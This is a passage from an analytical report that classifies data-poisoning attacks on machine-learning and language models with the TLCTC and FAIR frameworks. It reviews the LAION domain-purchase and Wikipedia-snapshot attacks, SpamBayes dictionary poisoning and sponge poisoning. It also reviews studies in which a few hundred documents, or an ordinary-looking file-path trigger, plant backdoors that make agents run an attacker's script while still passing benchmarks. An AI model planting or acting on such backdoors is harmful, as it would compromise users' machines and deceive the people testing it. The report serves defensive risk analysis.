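Goyal, Scott and Tucker (2025), in *A FAIR Taxonomy for Cyber Risk Scenarios*, want each scenario to specify a threat, an asset, a method and an effect. They replace "We might get hit by ransomware" with a scenario in which a gang attacks customer billing with encryption malware and extortion, causing downtime and ransom demands. They agree with Kreinz that "data breaches" and missing login controls are incomplete descriptions of risk, but they list ransomware as a method, while Kreinz considers it a label for an outcome. Their scenario is more useful than Kreinz's path for estimating a cost because it identifies what the firm would lose, but less useful for choosing a barrier because "encryption malware" leaves out the phishing email and the stolen password.

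Kreinz has proposed an optional extension to TLCTC that would use FAIR to estimate the financial risk of an attack path. It adds factors for the complexity of the sequence, for threats that compound one another, for how well controls work at the attack's speed, and for variation between paths. The repository includes a worked assessment of the criminal group Scattered Spider.

The speed factor seems the most promising, because FAIR's single vulnerability figure does not show whether a control could act in time. The other factors could easily count the same thing twice. If an analyst has already estimated the chance that each step succeeds, a long path will have a low overall probability, and a further adjustment for complexity would need its own evidence. The Open Group also assumes that FAIR's risk factors are independent, but the steps in a path are unlikely to be, since one skilled attacker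 may carry out all of them. Until someone compares its estimates with actual losses, the extension is better suited to comparing two defences on the same path than to setting a budget.

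## How data poisoning begins: causes and the loss of control

A company that learns it has suffered data poisoning knows that someone corrupted its training data, but not how. Much like a firm whose contractor reports only "ransomware", it has to find the cause before it can choose a preventive barrier.

Kreinz does not appear to have published a classification of data poisoning. The AI folder in the TLCTC repository contains ten attack paths, on subjects such as prompt injection (slipping instructions into text that a model reads) and rogue agents, but none is named for training data. The classifications below are this report's own application of Kreinz's published rules, and Kreinz might disagree with some of them.

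### Five routes to the same false label

Suppose the bookkeeper's mail provider trains its own spam filter. The training data comes from customers who mark emails as junk or wanted, a public collection of labelled emails, and paid workers who label the difficult cases. The provider keeps all of this data in a database on one server. A spammer who wants junk to pass as wanted has at least five ways to corrupt it.

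| Route | TLCTC path | A preventive barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Open many accounts and mark junk as wanted | #1 | Ignore marks from new accounts |
| Alter the public collection before the provider downloads it | #10 | Check the supplier and the copy before accepting it |
| Log in with a labeller's stolen password and change labels | #4 → #1 | Require a second login step |
| Exploit a coding mistake in the data server | #2, then further steps | Repair the software promptly |
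| Pose as the project manager and give a labeller false instructions | #9 | Have labellers confirm new instructions by phone |

All five causes can leave the same false label on the same letter, which is why people call them all poisoning, but a barrier that stops one may not stop another. A second login step won't stop a deceived labeller, who logs in properly and makes the changes in good faith. A spammer with many accounts uses the junk button as intended, so repairing the server doesn't help.

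The junk-button attack belongs to cluster #1, abuse of functions, because TLCTC assigns pure data manipulation to that cluster alone. Even a million false marks wouldn't make it a flooding attack (#6) if the server could process them easily. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) likewise observes that a poisoner does not need to hack the system's code or network. The provider can't patch the button and wants customers to keep using it.

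The #10 step comes when the provider accepts the public collection. The spammer's earlier steps took place at the publisher and could belong to any cluster. If the spammer used the publisher's stolen password, the whole path is `#4 → #1 → #10`, and the provider can act only on the last step.

The steps after #2 depend on what the flaw allows. A flaw that lets the spammer overwrite labels directly may need no further step. One that exposes an administrator's password leads to #4 and then #1, and one that lets the spammer run a program leads to #7. A labeller who takes a bribe logs in as themselves and has not been tricked, so this is also #1. However, neither ignoring new accounts nor confirming instructions would stop it.

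The route also limits what the attacker can change. Hershkovitz distinguishes label flipping, which changes only the labels, from clean-label poisoning, which alters the examples but leaves their labels correct, and from the injection of new examples. Someone with a labeller's password may be able to flip labels but not to write letters. A sender with no access to the labels could still try clean-label poisoning. The sender might write a newsletter that people really want and put an odd phrase in every issue, so that customers' honest marks teach the filter to trust the phrase. That is probably also #1 rather than #9, because the customers have judged the letters correctly and training them to label more carefully would not help.

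### Whether a poisoned example is foreign code

Kreinz's rule on foreign code probably doesn't apply to a backdoor, even though one could be described as a small program that the attacker has smuggled in as data. If the rule did apply, it would add a #7 step to every route in the table. TLCTC's definition of #7 covers binaries, scripts, macros, modules and commands given to an interpreter, whereas a training program doesn't execute anything written in a letter. It only measures the loss and adjusts the parameters. Running only approved programs, the usual barrier against #7, wouldn't help here either, because the training program is approved.

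Hershkovitz uses the term model poisoning for attacks that change a model's parameters directly, for example by tampering with a finished model that other people will build on. A firm that accepts such a model has suffered a #10 step, just as with a dataset. But some model file formats can also contain ordinary code that runs when someone opens the downloaded file. The path is then #10 followed by #7, whether or not the parameters have been changed.

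Model poisoning can also happen when several organisations train a model together and each proposes changes to its parameters. A participant who submits a harmful change is using access that the others granted, so this is #1. The organiser faces a problem similar to the mail provider's with the junk button.

### Tay in 2016

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages. Peter Lee of Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, without specifying it. Hershkovitz presents Tay as a case of data poisoning in which users quickly changed a model's behaviour by talking to it.

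It is unclear what the users changed. Many of the worst messages came from people telling Tay to repeat after them. If that was all they did, they exploited a careless feature and left the model unchanged. But other messages had no such prompt. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay brought up Hitler. Earlier conversations may have altered something stored in the system, but the line could also have come from text that Microsoft collected before the launch. Putting the same questions to copies of the system from before and after the release would have helped settle this, but Microsoft published no such comparison.

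Under TLCTC, the attack belongs to cluster #1 whether Tay was parroting its users or learning from them, since users typed ordinary messages into a system built to receive them. But the two explanations call for different barriers. Removing the repeat command would have stopped the parroting. If Tay was learning from its users, Microsoft needed to review conversations before training on them. The cluster alone is too broad to show which barrier Microsoft should have used.

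Tay is therefore good evidence that strangers could get a public chatbot to produce offensive words within hours, but much weaker evidence that they poisoned its training data.

### Buying a place in a web-scale dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence on how attackers can gain access to training data. LAION-400M, a dataset used to train image models, is a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, each with a caption. Developers download the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the list was compiled. In the meantime, some of the domain names expire, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the dataset.

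The researchers showed that an attacker could have gained access to about 40,000 images for $60, or roughly seven images for a cent. They did not release a poisoned dataset themselves, so the $60 is the price of access alone. Whether 40,000 images are enough depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

The same work described a second attack, on datasets built from periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia. An attacker who knows when the next copy is due makes a false edit just beforehand. The edit remains in the copy even if volunteers reverse it on the site within the hour.

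Both attacks would reach a developer through #10. The Wikipedia edit starts as an abuse of the normal editing form (#1) and becomes a #10 step when a developer accepts the copy. With LAION-400M, the attacker buys a lapsed domain and becomes its rightful owner, without altering the list or breaking into anything. The weakness is the developer's assumption that an address still leads to the image that the compilers saw. An analyst could argue for #1 here, because buying a lapsed domain is an ordinary use of the domain system. But #10 is more useful for choosing a barrier, since the developer can compare each download with a fingerprint of the original image but cannot control the sale of domains.

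The attacker in this case controls the image but not the caption, which is fixed in the list. This limits the attacker only partly, because they can read the captions before choosing which domains to buy.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Hershkovitz lists four prominent "real-world" cases of data poisoning. One is Tay, and two are research studies: the 2023 work on LAION and Wikipedia, and a 2018 study that poisoned data used to predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The fourth is the Pravda Network, a Russian-linked operation that Hershkovitz tracks up to 2025. It places manipulated content where AI developers are likely to collect it, including in several language editions of Wikipedia.

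The Pravda case is evidence that a state-aligned group can get material into public sources, but not that any model has learned from it. Hershkovitz says only that the content may later enter training data or be retrieved, meaning that a chatbot looks up the page while answering. If a chatbot repeats a false article it has looked up, its parameters have not changed, and it will stop once the article is gone. Hershkovitz also counts the corruption of such reference sources as data poisoning. This wider definition is reasonable for a government worried about false answers, but it covers both bad pages and bad models, which need different repairs.

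Security companies face a form of data poisoning in their own tools. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, study systems that automatically collect and process reports of new attacks from public sources. Fake reports planted in those sources can reach the systems. If a company later trains a model on the collected reports, an attacker can add to the training data just by posting on a public forum.

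Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, is an open campaign against AI companies. Futurism describes its aim as sabotaging AI models through their training data. According to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, which reposts reporting by The Register, the campaign asks website operators to add links that feed poisoned data to AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. It was inspired by Anthropic research suggesting that a few malicious documents could degrade a model.

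The website owners take part willingly and the crawler works as designed, so the attack on a company that crawls the web itself is a #1 step. TLCTC's notation could record each participating website as a carrier, like the phone company that relays a fraudulent text message. If another organisation crawls the web and the AI company downloads its collection, the path becomes #1 followed by #10. The company would then have to rely on the other organisation's filtering or repeat it.

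Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that people directly involved in AI development conceived the project. The Register's anonymous source claims that its members work for major American AI companies. Where they work does not affect the TLCTC cluster, because TLCTC leaves out actors. It would matter a good deal to the barriers if one of those employees corrupted the data from the inside, since a filter on incoming web pages would not catch it.

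The reports establish Poison Fountain's aims and methods, but not that it has damaged a model. Most of the evidence on poisoning in use has the same limitation. Hershkovitz's summary calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", while a later chapter says that attacks on the training of deployed language models remain largely theoretical. Both statements are defensible because the first is about access and the second is about results. Confirmed cases would also be scarce if most victims never noticed the poisoning or kept quiet about it.

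### When the developer loses control

In the break-in at the bookkeeper's firm, the central event was easy to identify because the stranger's login either succeeded or failed, but poisoning has no single step that clearly marks the loss of control. Suppose the spammer starts marking junk as wanted on 1 March. The provider copies the month's marks into its training set on 10 March, trains a new filter on 20 March and puts it into use on 1 April. The junk arrives in May. One could say the provider lost control on 10 March, 20 March or 1 April.

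Placing the central event on 10 March, when the provider accepts the data, fits TLCTC best. The framework also places #10 at the moment of acceptance, and from then on someone else has partly decided what is in the provider's training set. Because the training data has already lost its integrity, a later central event would put a data risk event on the left of the diagram, where TLCTC allows only causes. The 10 March date directs detection to incoming data, while the provider can still see which account or supplier each record came from.

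A company that collects text from the web accepts false statements all the time, and most of them do no noticeable harm. If each one counted as a loss of control, the central event would happen constantly. Finding the deliberate ones is also hard. Suppose 0.01% of a dataset is poisoned, as in the LAION example, and a reviewer checks 1,000 records chosen at random. The sample has a 1 − 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10%, chance of containing at least one poisoned record. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to check about 30,000 records, and would still have to recognise the poisoned one.

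The case for 20 March, when the provider trains the filter, is that the damage then becomes hard to undo. On 19 March the provider could have deleted the false marks and lost nothing. After training, deleting them doesn't change the filter's parameters, so the provider has to retrain or repair it. To detect the attack at that stage, the provider has to test the new filter, for example by comparing its decisions with those of the previous one on the same letters. Hershkovitz warns that a well-designed attack leaves a model's accuracy on clean test data unchanged, so a good overall score offers little reassurance. Training is also gradual, and the provider can't tell in advance whether the spammer's marks will have a strong effect or honest customers' marks will outweigh them.

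The last candidate is 1 April, when the provider puts the filter into use. Until then the filter has made no decisions about anyone's mail, and the provider can still discard it. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, a companion to ATT&CK, gives this view some support by placing poisoning under a tactic called "AI Attack Staging", alongside other ways of preparing an attack. If this date is chosen, detection means monitoring the filter's decisions. That works for a filter that starts to let all kinds of junk through, but it fails for a backdoor, which has no visible effect until the attacker uses the trigger. Hershkovitz describes such dormant poisoning as a way to prepare an effect long before a crisis. Using the date of deployment also works badly for a developer who publishes a model for download, since strangers then decide when to put it into use.

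The choice of central event changes how a provider classifies its controls.

| Control | Central event: data accepted | Central event: model trained | Central event: model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen records on arrival | Preventive | Preventive | Preventive |
| Screen the stored data before training | Mitigating | Preventive | Preventive |
| Test the trained model before release | Mitigating | Mitigating | Preventive |
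| Monitor the model's decisions | Mitigating | Mitigating | Mitigating |

These labels matter because CCPS expects more of a preventive barrier, which must be able to stop the sequence on its own. Suppose a program that screens stored data catches 99% of 40,000 poisoned images. It is an excellent mitigating barrier but may not qualify as a preventive one, because it leaves 400 images in place, and if the Anthropic result holds for that model, a few hundred could be enough for the attack to succeed. A developer that centres its bow-tie on training should therefore be more reluctant to count such a program as protection than one that centres it on acceptance.

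The choice of central event also affects how incidents are recorded. Suppose the provider notices that a thousand accounts, all opened in the same week, have been marking junk as wanted, and it deletes their marks before training on them. It would record a loss of control followed by a recovery if the central event is acceptance, but a near miss if the central event is training. The choice therefore changes the provider's annual figures and any comparison with a company that chose differently.

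For a company that trains its own models in separate runs, training seems the best central event. Removing the bad data is a complete remedy only until training begins, and the company knows exactly when that happens. Chaining bow-ties, as CHASE does with network zones, can answer the objection that integrity is lost earlier. The first bow-tie covers the dataset, and its central event is the acceptance of bad data. The consequence is a corrupted training set, which becomes a cause in a second bow-tie covering the model. A company that only downloads finished models needs only the first bow-tie, with the model in place of the dataset.

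Some systems, possibly including Tay, learn from each message as it arrives. They accept data, train on it and use what they learned almost at once, so the developer has no time to screen stored data or test a new version. Before any attack, the developer needs to set a limit on how much such a system can learn from any one person in a day.

### Sorting poisoning by the attacker's objective

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems whose current edition dates from 2025, classifies poisoning mainly by the attacker's objective. For models that classify or predict, it distinguishes between availability poisoning, which makes the model worse in general; targeted poisoning, which causes errors on a few chosen inputs; and backdoor poisoning. The taxonomy is not consistently organised by objective, since it has a separate category for model poisoning, which is a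 means of attack, and discusses the poisoning of generative models under supply-chain attacks.

A tester needs to know the attacker's objective. A spammer who wants the filter to fail on everything will lower its overall accuracy, which a routine test can detect. A spammer who plants a trigger phrase will leave overall accuracy about the same, so the tester has to search for unusual behaviour on particular inputs. If both spammers used the junk button, an analyst could write `#1 + [DRE: I]` for each of them, and the records would not show that the two attacks call for different tests.

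NIST's categories group together attacks that have different causes. A backdoor planted through an email service's junk button and one planted in a downloaded dataset are both backdoor poisoning, although the first provider should have limited new accounts and the second should have checked its supplier. NIST separately describes what an attacker might control, such as the labels or part of the training data. This is closer to a cause, but an attacker can gain control of the labels either by stealing a password or by deceiving a labeller.

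The two schemes also depend on different evidence, since TLCTC needs the attacker's route and NIST needs the objective. An investigator who finds a thousand suspicious accounts in the logs knows the route but may have to guess the objective. If a researcher finds a backdoor in a published model, its function is known, but how it got there may never be. TLCTC's rules would then require the researcher to record an unresolved step, without attaching the loss to it, so only NIST's term would be informative.

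NIST and TLCTC define "availability" differently. If poisoning leaves a spam filter running but wrong half the time, NIST calls it availability poisoning because the filter is no longer reliable enough to use. Under TLCTC's definitions, this is a loss of integrity, since nothing is missing or out of reach. Anyone who combines records from the two schemes has to translate the term first.

The AI Exchange, a guide from OWASP, instead divides the poisoning of models during development by point of entry into data poisoning, poisoning in the development environment and poisoning through the supply chain. This is nearer to TLCTC and easier to apply, since a developer usually knows which point of entry is involved. But the spammer's false marks, the stolen password and the deceived labeller would presumably all count as data poisoning, so a developer would still need something like TLCTC's clusters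 to tell them apart.

An incident record can include both the route and the objective. If it read "#10, backdoor", one team would look into the supplier while another searched for a trigger. "#1, objective unknown" would at least make clear that nobody has identified the objective yet.

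## Integrity and availability losses from poisoned training data

An incident record that gives the attacker's route and objective still leaves out what the victim lost. A spammer who corrupts a filter's training data may get junk into people's inboxes or make the filter so bad that everyone turns it off. Researchers have measured both kinds of damage since 2008, first on spam filters and later on language models.

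### A useless spam filter

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (a sign of wanted mail) and 1 (a sign of junk). It combines the scores of the most telling words in a letter, then sorts the letter as wanted, junk or unsure. The raw score of a word *w* is

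*P*(*w*) = *N*<sub>H</sub>*N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) / [*N*<sub>H</sub>*N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) + *N*<sub>S</sub>*N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*)],

where *N*<sub>S</sub> and *N*<sub>H</sub> are the numbers of junk and wanted letters in the training set, and *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) and *N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*) are the numbers of each that contain the word.

The researchers assumed that an attacker could only send spam, which would be correctly labeled as spam in the filter's training data. They put an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words in each attack message, so the filter learned to associate ordinary words with spam. The training set had 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack messages, about 1%, made the filter reject so much legitimate mail that most users would gain nothing from using the filter. A list of 90,000 words from online newsgroups worked even better than the dictionary because it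 included the slang and misspellings people use in email.

So few messages were enough because the attack does most of its damage through rarer words, whose scores rise sharply under the formula. Suppose the word "escrow" appears in five of the 5,000 wanted letters and in no junk. Its raw score is 0. After the attack, 101 of the 106 letters that contain it are junk, and its score is 0.95. A common word such as "invoice", which appears in 500 wanted letters and ten junk ones, rises only from 0.02 to 0.18.

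The 1% figure understates how much text the attacker has to add, though, because each attack message is very long. The 204 messages in the newsgroup version contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a narrower attack, in which a contractor wants a rival's bid to land in the victim's junk folder. The contractor sends the victim junk email containing words that the bid will probably use, such as the rival's name and products. With 300 attack emails added to a 5,000-message inbox, guessing 30% of the bid's words was enough to change how the filter sorted 60% of the target emails. The test used only 20 target emails, so the 60% figure is rough.

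The researchers classed both attacks as availability attacks because both make the filter reject wanted mail. They used "integrity" only for attacks that let junk through.

### Backdoors and the three kinds of poisoning

In 2017, researchers began planting backdoors in image classifiers. In the best-known example, a classifier read street signs correctly but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. Unlike the dictionary attack, a backdoor leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs intact, so its owner has no reason to turn it off.

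*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers and describes the same three main kinds of poisoning as NIST, but calls availability poisoning *indiscriminate*. The dictionary attack is indiscriminate, while the attack on the rival's bid is *targeted*. A *backdoor* attack adds training examples that contain a trigger and carry a label the attacker chose, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that label.

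In a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker must know something about the input in advance but does not need to alter it later. A backdoor lets the attacker choose after training which inputs the model will mishandle, but the attacker must insert the trigger into those inputs.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

All three kinds fit one mathematical form, with one optimisation inside another. Let *D* be a set of *n* clean examples, each consisting of an input *x* and its correct label *y*. The attacker adds a set *P* of *m* poisoned examples. As before, *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the prediction of a model with parameters θ, and *L* is the loss. The learner chooses the parameters that make the average loss smallest:

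θ\*(*P*) = argmin<sub>θ</sub> [1/(*n* + *m*)] Σ<sub>(*x*,*y*) in *D* ∪ *P*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), *y*).

Here "argmin" means the value of θ that minimises the expression, and *D* ∪ *P* is the clean and poisoned data together. The attacker chooses the poison that gives the best result after this training:

*P*\* = argmax<sub>*P* in *Q*</sub> *A*(θ\*(*P*)),

where *Q* contains every set of examples that the attacker is able to add, and *A* is the attacker's score for the trained model. Only *A* differs between the three kinds.

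| Kind | The attacker's score *A* |
|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | The average loss on clean test examples |
| Targeted | Minus the average loss on the chosen inputs, each paired with the wrong label the attacker wants |
| Backdoor | Minus the average loss on inputs with the trigger added, each paired with the attacker's label |

An attacker who wants a backdoor to stay hidden would also subtract the model's loss on clean test examples from the attack's score, so that poor general accuracy lowers the score.

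A simple example is a learner with one parameter, fitted to minimise the squared distance to its data. The fitted value is the average of the data. Suppose the clean numbers average 0 and the attacker can add numbers no larger than 10. If 1% of the data is poisoned with tens, the fitted value is 0.1 instead of 0, and the average squared error on clean data rises by 0.1², or 0.01. If 2% is poisoned, the error rises by 0.04, so doubling the share of poisoned data quadruples the increase in error.

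The problem is much harder for a real model, because evaluating each candidate *P* takes a complete training run. SpamBayes is an exception because, as Nelson and colleagues point out, changing one word's score doesn't affect another's, and raising a word's score never makes an email look less like junk. The best attack message therefore contains every word the victim might receive, and a dictionary is an easy approximation. Attackers who can't see the victim's data may optimise their poison against a substitute model and hope that it works on the real one.

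In most experiments on language models, researchers write some plausible poison, train a model on it and measure the effect, without solving the optimisation problem. An attacker who optimised the poison might therefore need less of it than the researchers report.

### Sponge poisoning

A model can also give correct answers too slowly to be useful. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack that raises a neural network's energy use and delay while preserving its accuracy. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, many of which output zero for any given input. Some chips save time and energy by skipping multiplications by zero. Earlier research estimated that these make up 44% of a network's operations on average. Sponge poisoning makes more neurons give a non-zero output, so the chip can skip fewer multiplications.

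The attacker trains the network to minimise

Σ<sub>(*x*,*y*) in *D*</sub> *L*(*f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), *y*) − λ Σ<sub>(*x*,*y*) in *S*</sub> *E*(*x*, θ),

where *S* is a small part of the training set *D*, *E* estimates how many neurons fire on input *x*, and λ sets how much the attacker values wasted energy compared with accuracy. An exact count of firing neurons would change in jumps, which training can't follow. The researchers therefore counted each neuron as φ²/(φ² + σ), where φ is its output and σ is a small positive number. This is 0 when the neuron is silent and close to 1 when φ² is much larger than σ.

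On three datasets and two network designs, the attack almost cancelled the benefit of the special chips. The size of *S* made little difference. An attacker can also tune the attack to stay under the customer's energy limit, so a customer who checks accuracy and maximum energy use could still accept the model.

Suppose the mail provider's filter handles 100 messages a second because its chip skips 44% of the work. If every neuron now fires and processing time rises in proportion, it handles 56. With 80 messages arriving each second, a queue with room for 30,000 fills in about 21 minutes. The mail server then stops accepting messages, even though nobody has flooded it. No accuracy test would detect this loss of availability, because the filter still sorts every message correctly.

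Sponge poisoning isn't strictly data poisoning as defined earlier, because the attacker controls the training, or at least some of the parameter updates, and can leave the examples clean. This can happen when the victim pays an outside company to train the model. Because the attacker also trains the model, the two-level problem becomes a single-level one.

### Language models up to 2025

Early attacks on language models targeted the training that comes after a model has learned from web text. In 2023, Wan and colleagues made a model treat chosen phrases as negative by adding as few as 100 poisoned examples at that stage. Developers usually curate that data closely, but anyone can put text on the web.

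Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested four attacks that poison the data used in pre-training, the stage that uses web text. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used clean data to give each model ordinary post-training, which turns it into a helpful and harmless chatbot.

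| Attack | Intended behaviour | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish when a trigger is present | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Context extraction | Repeating the prompt when a trigger is present | Persisted, and worked better on larger models |
| Jailbreak | Obeying harmful requests when a trigger is present | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
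| Belief manipulation | Preferring a chosen product or false fact, with no trigger | Persisted |

An answer counted as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. If the model gives the text's *k* tokens the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>k</sub>, the perplexity is exp[−(1/*k*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>]. A value of 100 means a typical token had a probability of 1%. The denial-of-service attack still worked when only a million training tokens, or 0.001% of the total, were poisoned.

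Belief manipulation causes a loss of integrity. One poisoned model output the false claim that California is larger than Texas, along with false areas for both. The jailbreak attack failed to make the models comply with harmful requests, but they often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. An attacker trying to corrupt the model's judgment would instead have made it unusable.

In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues poisoned the Pile, a popular collection of training text, with medical misinformation. One of their examples of misinformation was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a skull without anaesthesia. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that replacing 0.001% of the training data with misinformation raised harmful answers by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks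 stayed the same. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where Alber's team works, the usual medical benchmarks also failed to detect the poisoned models.

The prompts in that test were adversarial, so the 4.8% doesn't measure how often an ordinary patient would get dangerous advice. Artsi and colleagues also give no baseline, so the rise can't be compared with how common harmful answers already were. The finding about benchmarks matters more, because a developer could release a poisoned model after it passed all the usual tests.

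### About 250 documents

Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so they couldn't tell whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. In practice, larger models learn from more text. A 13-billion-parameter model might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is about 155,000 documents of the size used in the next experiment.

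For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The others, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on half or twice that amount. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random places in the training data.

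They then asked the models to continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the outputs. An increase above 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the necessary share fell more than twentyfold while the number of documents stayed the same.

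In SpamBayes, the score of "escrow" depends on how many junk and wanted emails contain it. Adding a million emails without the word, half of them junk, would leave its score at 0.95. A trigger is similarly rare in a language model's clean training text, so adding more clean text seldom contradicts what the model has learned about the trigger. The comparison is imperfect because a language model uses the same parameters for all its text, and training on other text can make it forget the trigger.

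In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as their share varied from 0.1% to 5%. When training continued on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when they poisoned the fine-tuning data of a finished chatbot to make it obey harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

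The study left two large gaps. It did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training, and it tested only a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want.

### What 2026 added and corrected

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both gaps. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. Its trigger could be a rare string of symbols or an ordinary-looking file path containing an AI company's name.

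With the file-path trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the smaller agents. With the rare string, even the largest agent did so on only 10.5%. The agents never issued the command on ordinary command-line tasks, and their general abilities matched those of clean models. Pre-training backdoors can therefore survive clean post-training, at least in models of this size.

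These results don't establish that 250 documents would be enough for such an attack. At 0.1%, the corpus contained 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues found some successes at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the number in the 250 documents, but the high success rates came with far more poisoned tokens.

*TARE* (2026) found that the effect of poisoning a 410-million-parameter model levelled off at 250 documents, in line with the 2025 result, but *SilentCall* (2026) suggests that 250 is not a universal number. It tested hidden tool calls, in which an agent uses a program the user didn't ask for, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.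 The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data here too, but the number needed was several times larger. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold across these runs, so they are a much less severe test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) proposes a mathematical reason why dilution helps the defender less than expected. If the poisoned share of the data is π, the trigger's strength must be proportional to π<sup>−1/2</sup> in a model that can't learn new features of its input, but only to π<sup>−1/4</sup> in one that can. When the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the first model needs a trigger 100 times as strong and the second needs one only ten times as strong. The result doesn't show that the number of poisoned examples needed is constant, and the analysis covers only a single artificial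 neuron, which is far simpler than a language model.

Adding clean data can make poisoned training data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from a copy without the German instruction, the resulting model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect.

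Their explanation resembles a problem with one equation and two unknowns. Let *a* be the effect of the task (writing lists of numbers) and *b* the effect of the trigger (the name). Every poisoned example has both, so the model learns only that *a* + *b* = 1. Training tends to attribute most of the effect to the task, and little of it carries over to other conversations. In the clean examples, the task appears without the name and *a* = 0, so *b* must be 1.

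The same thing happened in a small image classifier. The researchers trained it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled as 7. It then misread 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and the clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. Not every model needs the contrast with clean data. In one run with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, a smaller model reached 74%. But an attack that fails when a researcher tests the poisoned examples alone may still work in the full dataset.

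All of this concerns backdoors. For general damage, the share of poisoned data still seems to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with randomly corrupted text and compared them with clean models of the same design. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text,

Δ = *P*<sub>poisoned</sub>/*P*<sub>clean</sub> − 1 ≈ *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>,

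where *P*<sub>poisoned</sub> and *P*<sub>clean</sub> are the two models' perplexities, ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with model size and as training went on.

The one-parameter learner, whose error quadrupled when the poison doubled, has *a* = 2. Halder and colleagues prove that *a* is generally 2 whenever the loss changes smoothly with the poison and the clean model is at its optimum. Their language models had exponents that weren't whole numbers, so at least one of these assumptions must fail. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because rare examples contain useful information. A learner that limits the influence of extreme examples gets some protection from poison but also learns less from rare clean examples. In a simplified model with one plausible setting, the exponent is 0.6 or 1.33, depending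 on how much data there is per parameter. Doubling the poison would then multiply the damage by 1.5 or 2.5 instead of 4, but very small shares of poison would do more damage than an exponent of 2 predicts. This explanation is still a hypothesis for real language models.

### Gibberish as a loss of integrity or availability

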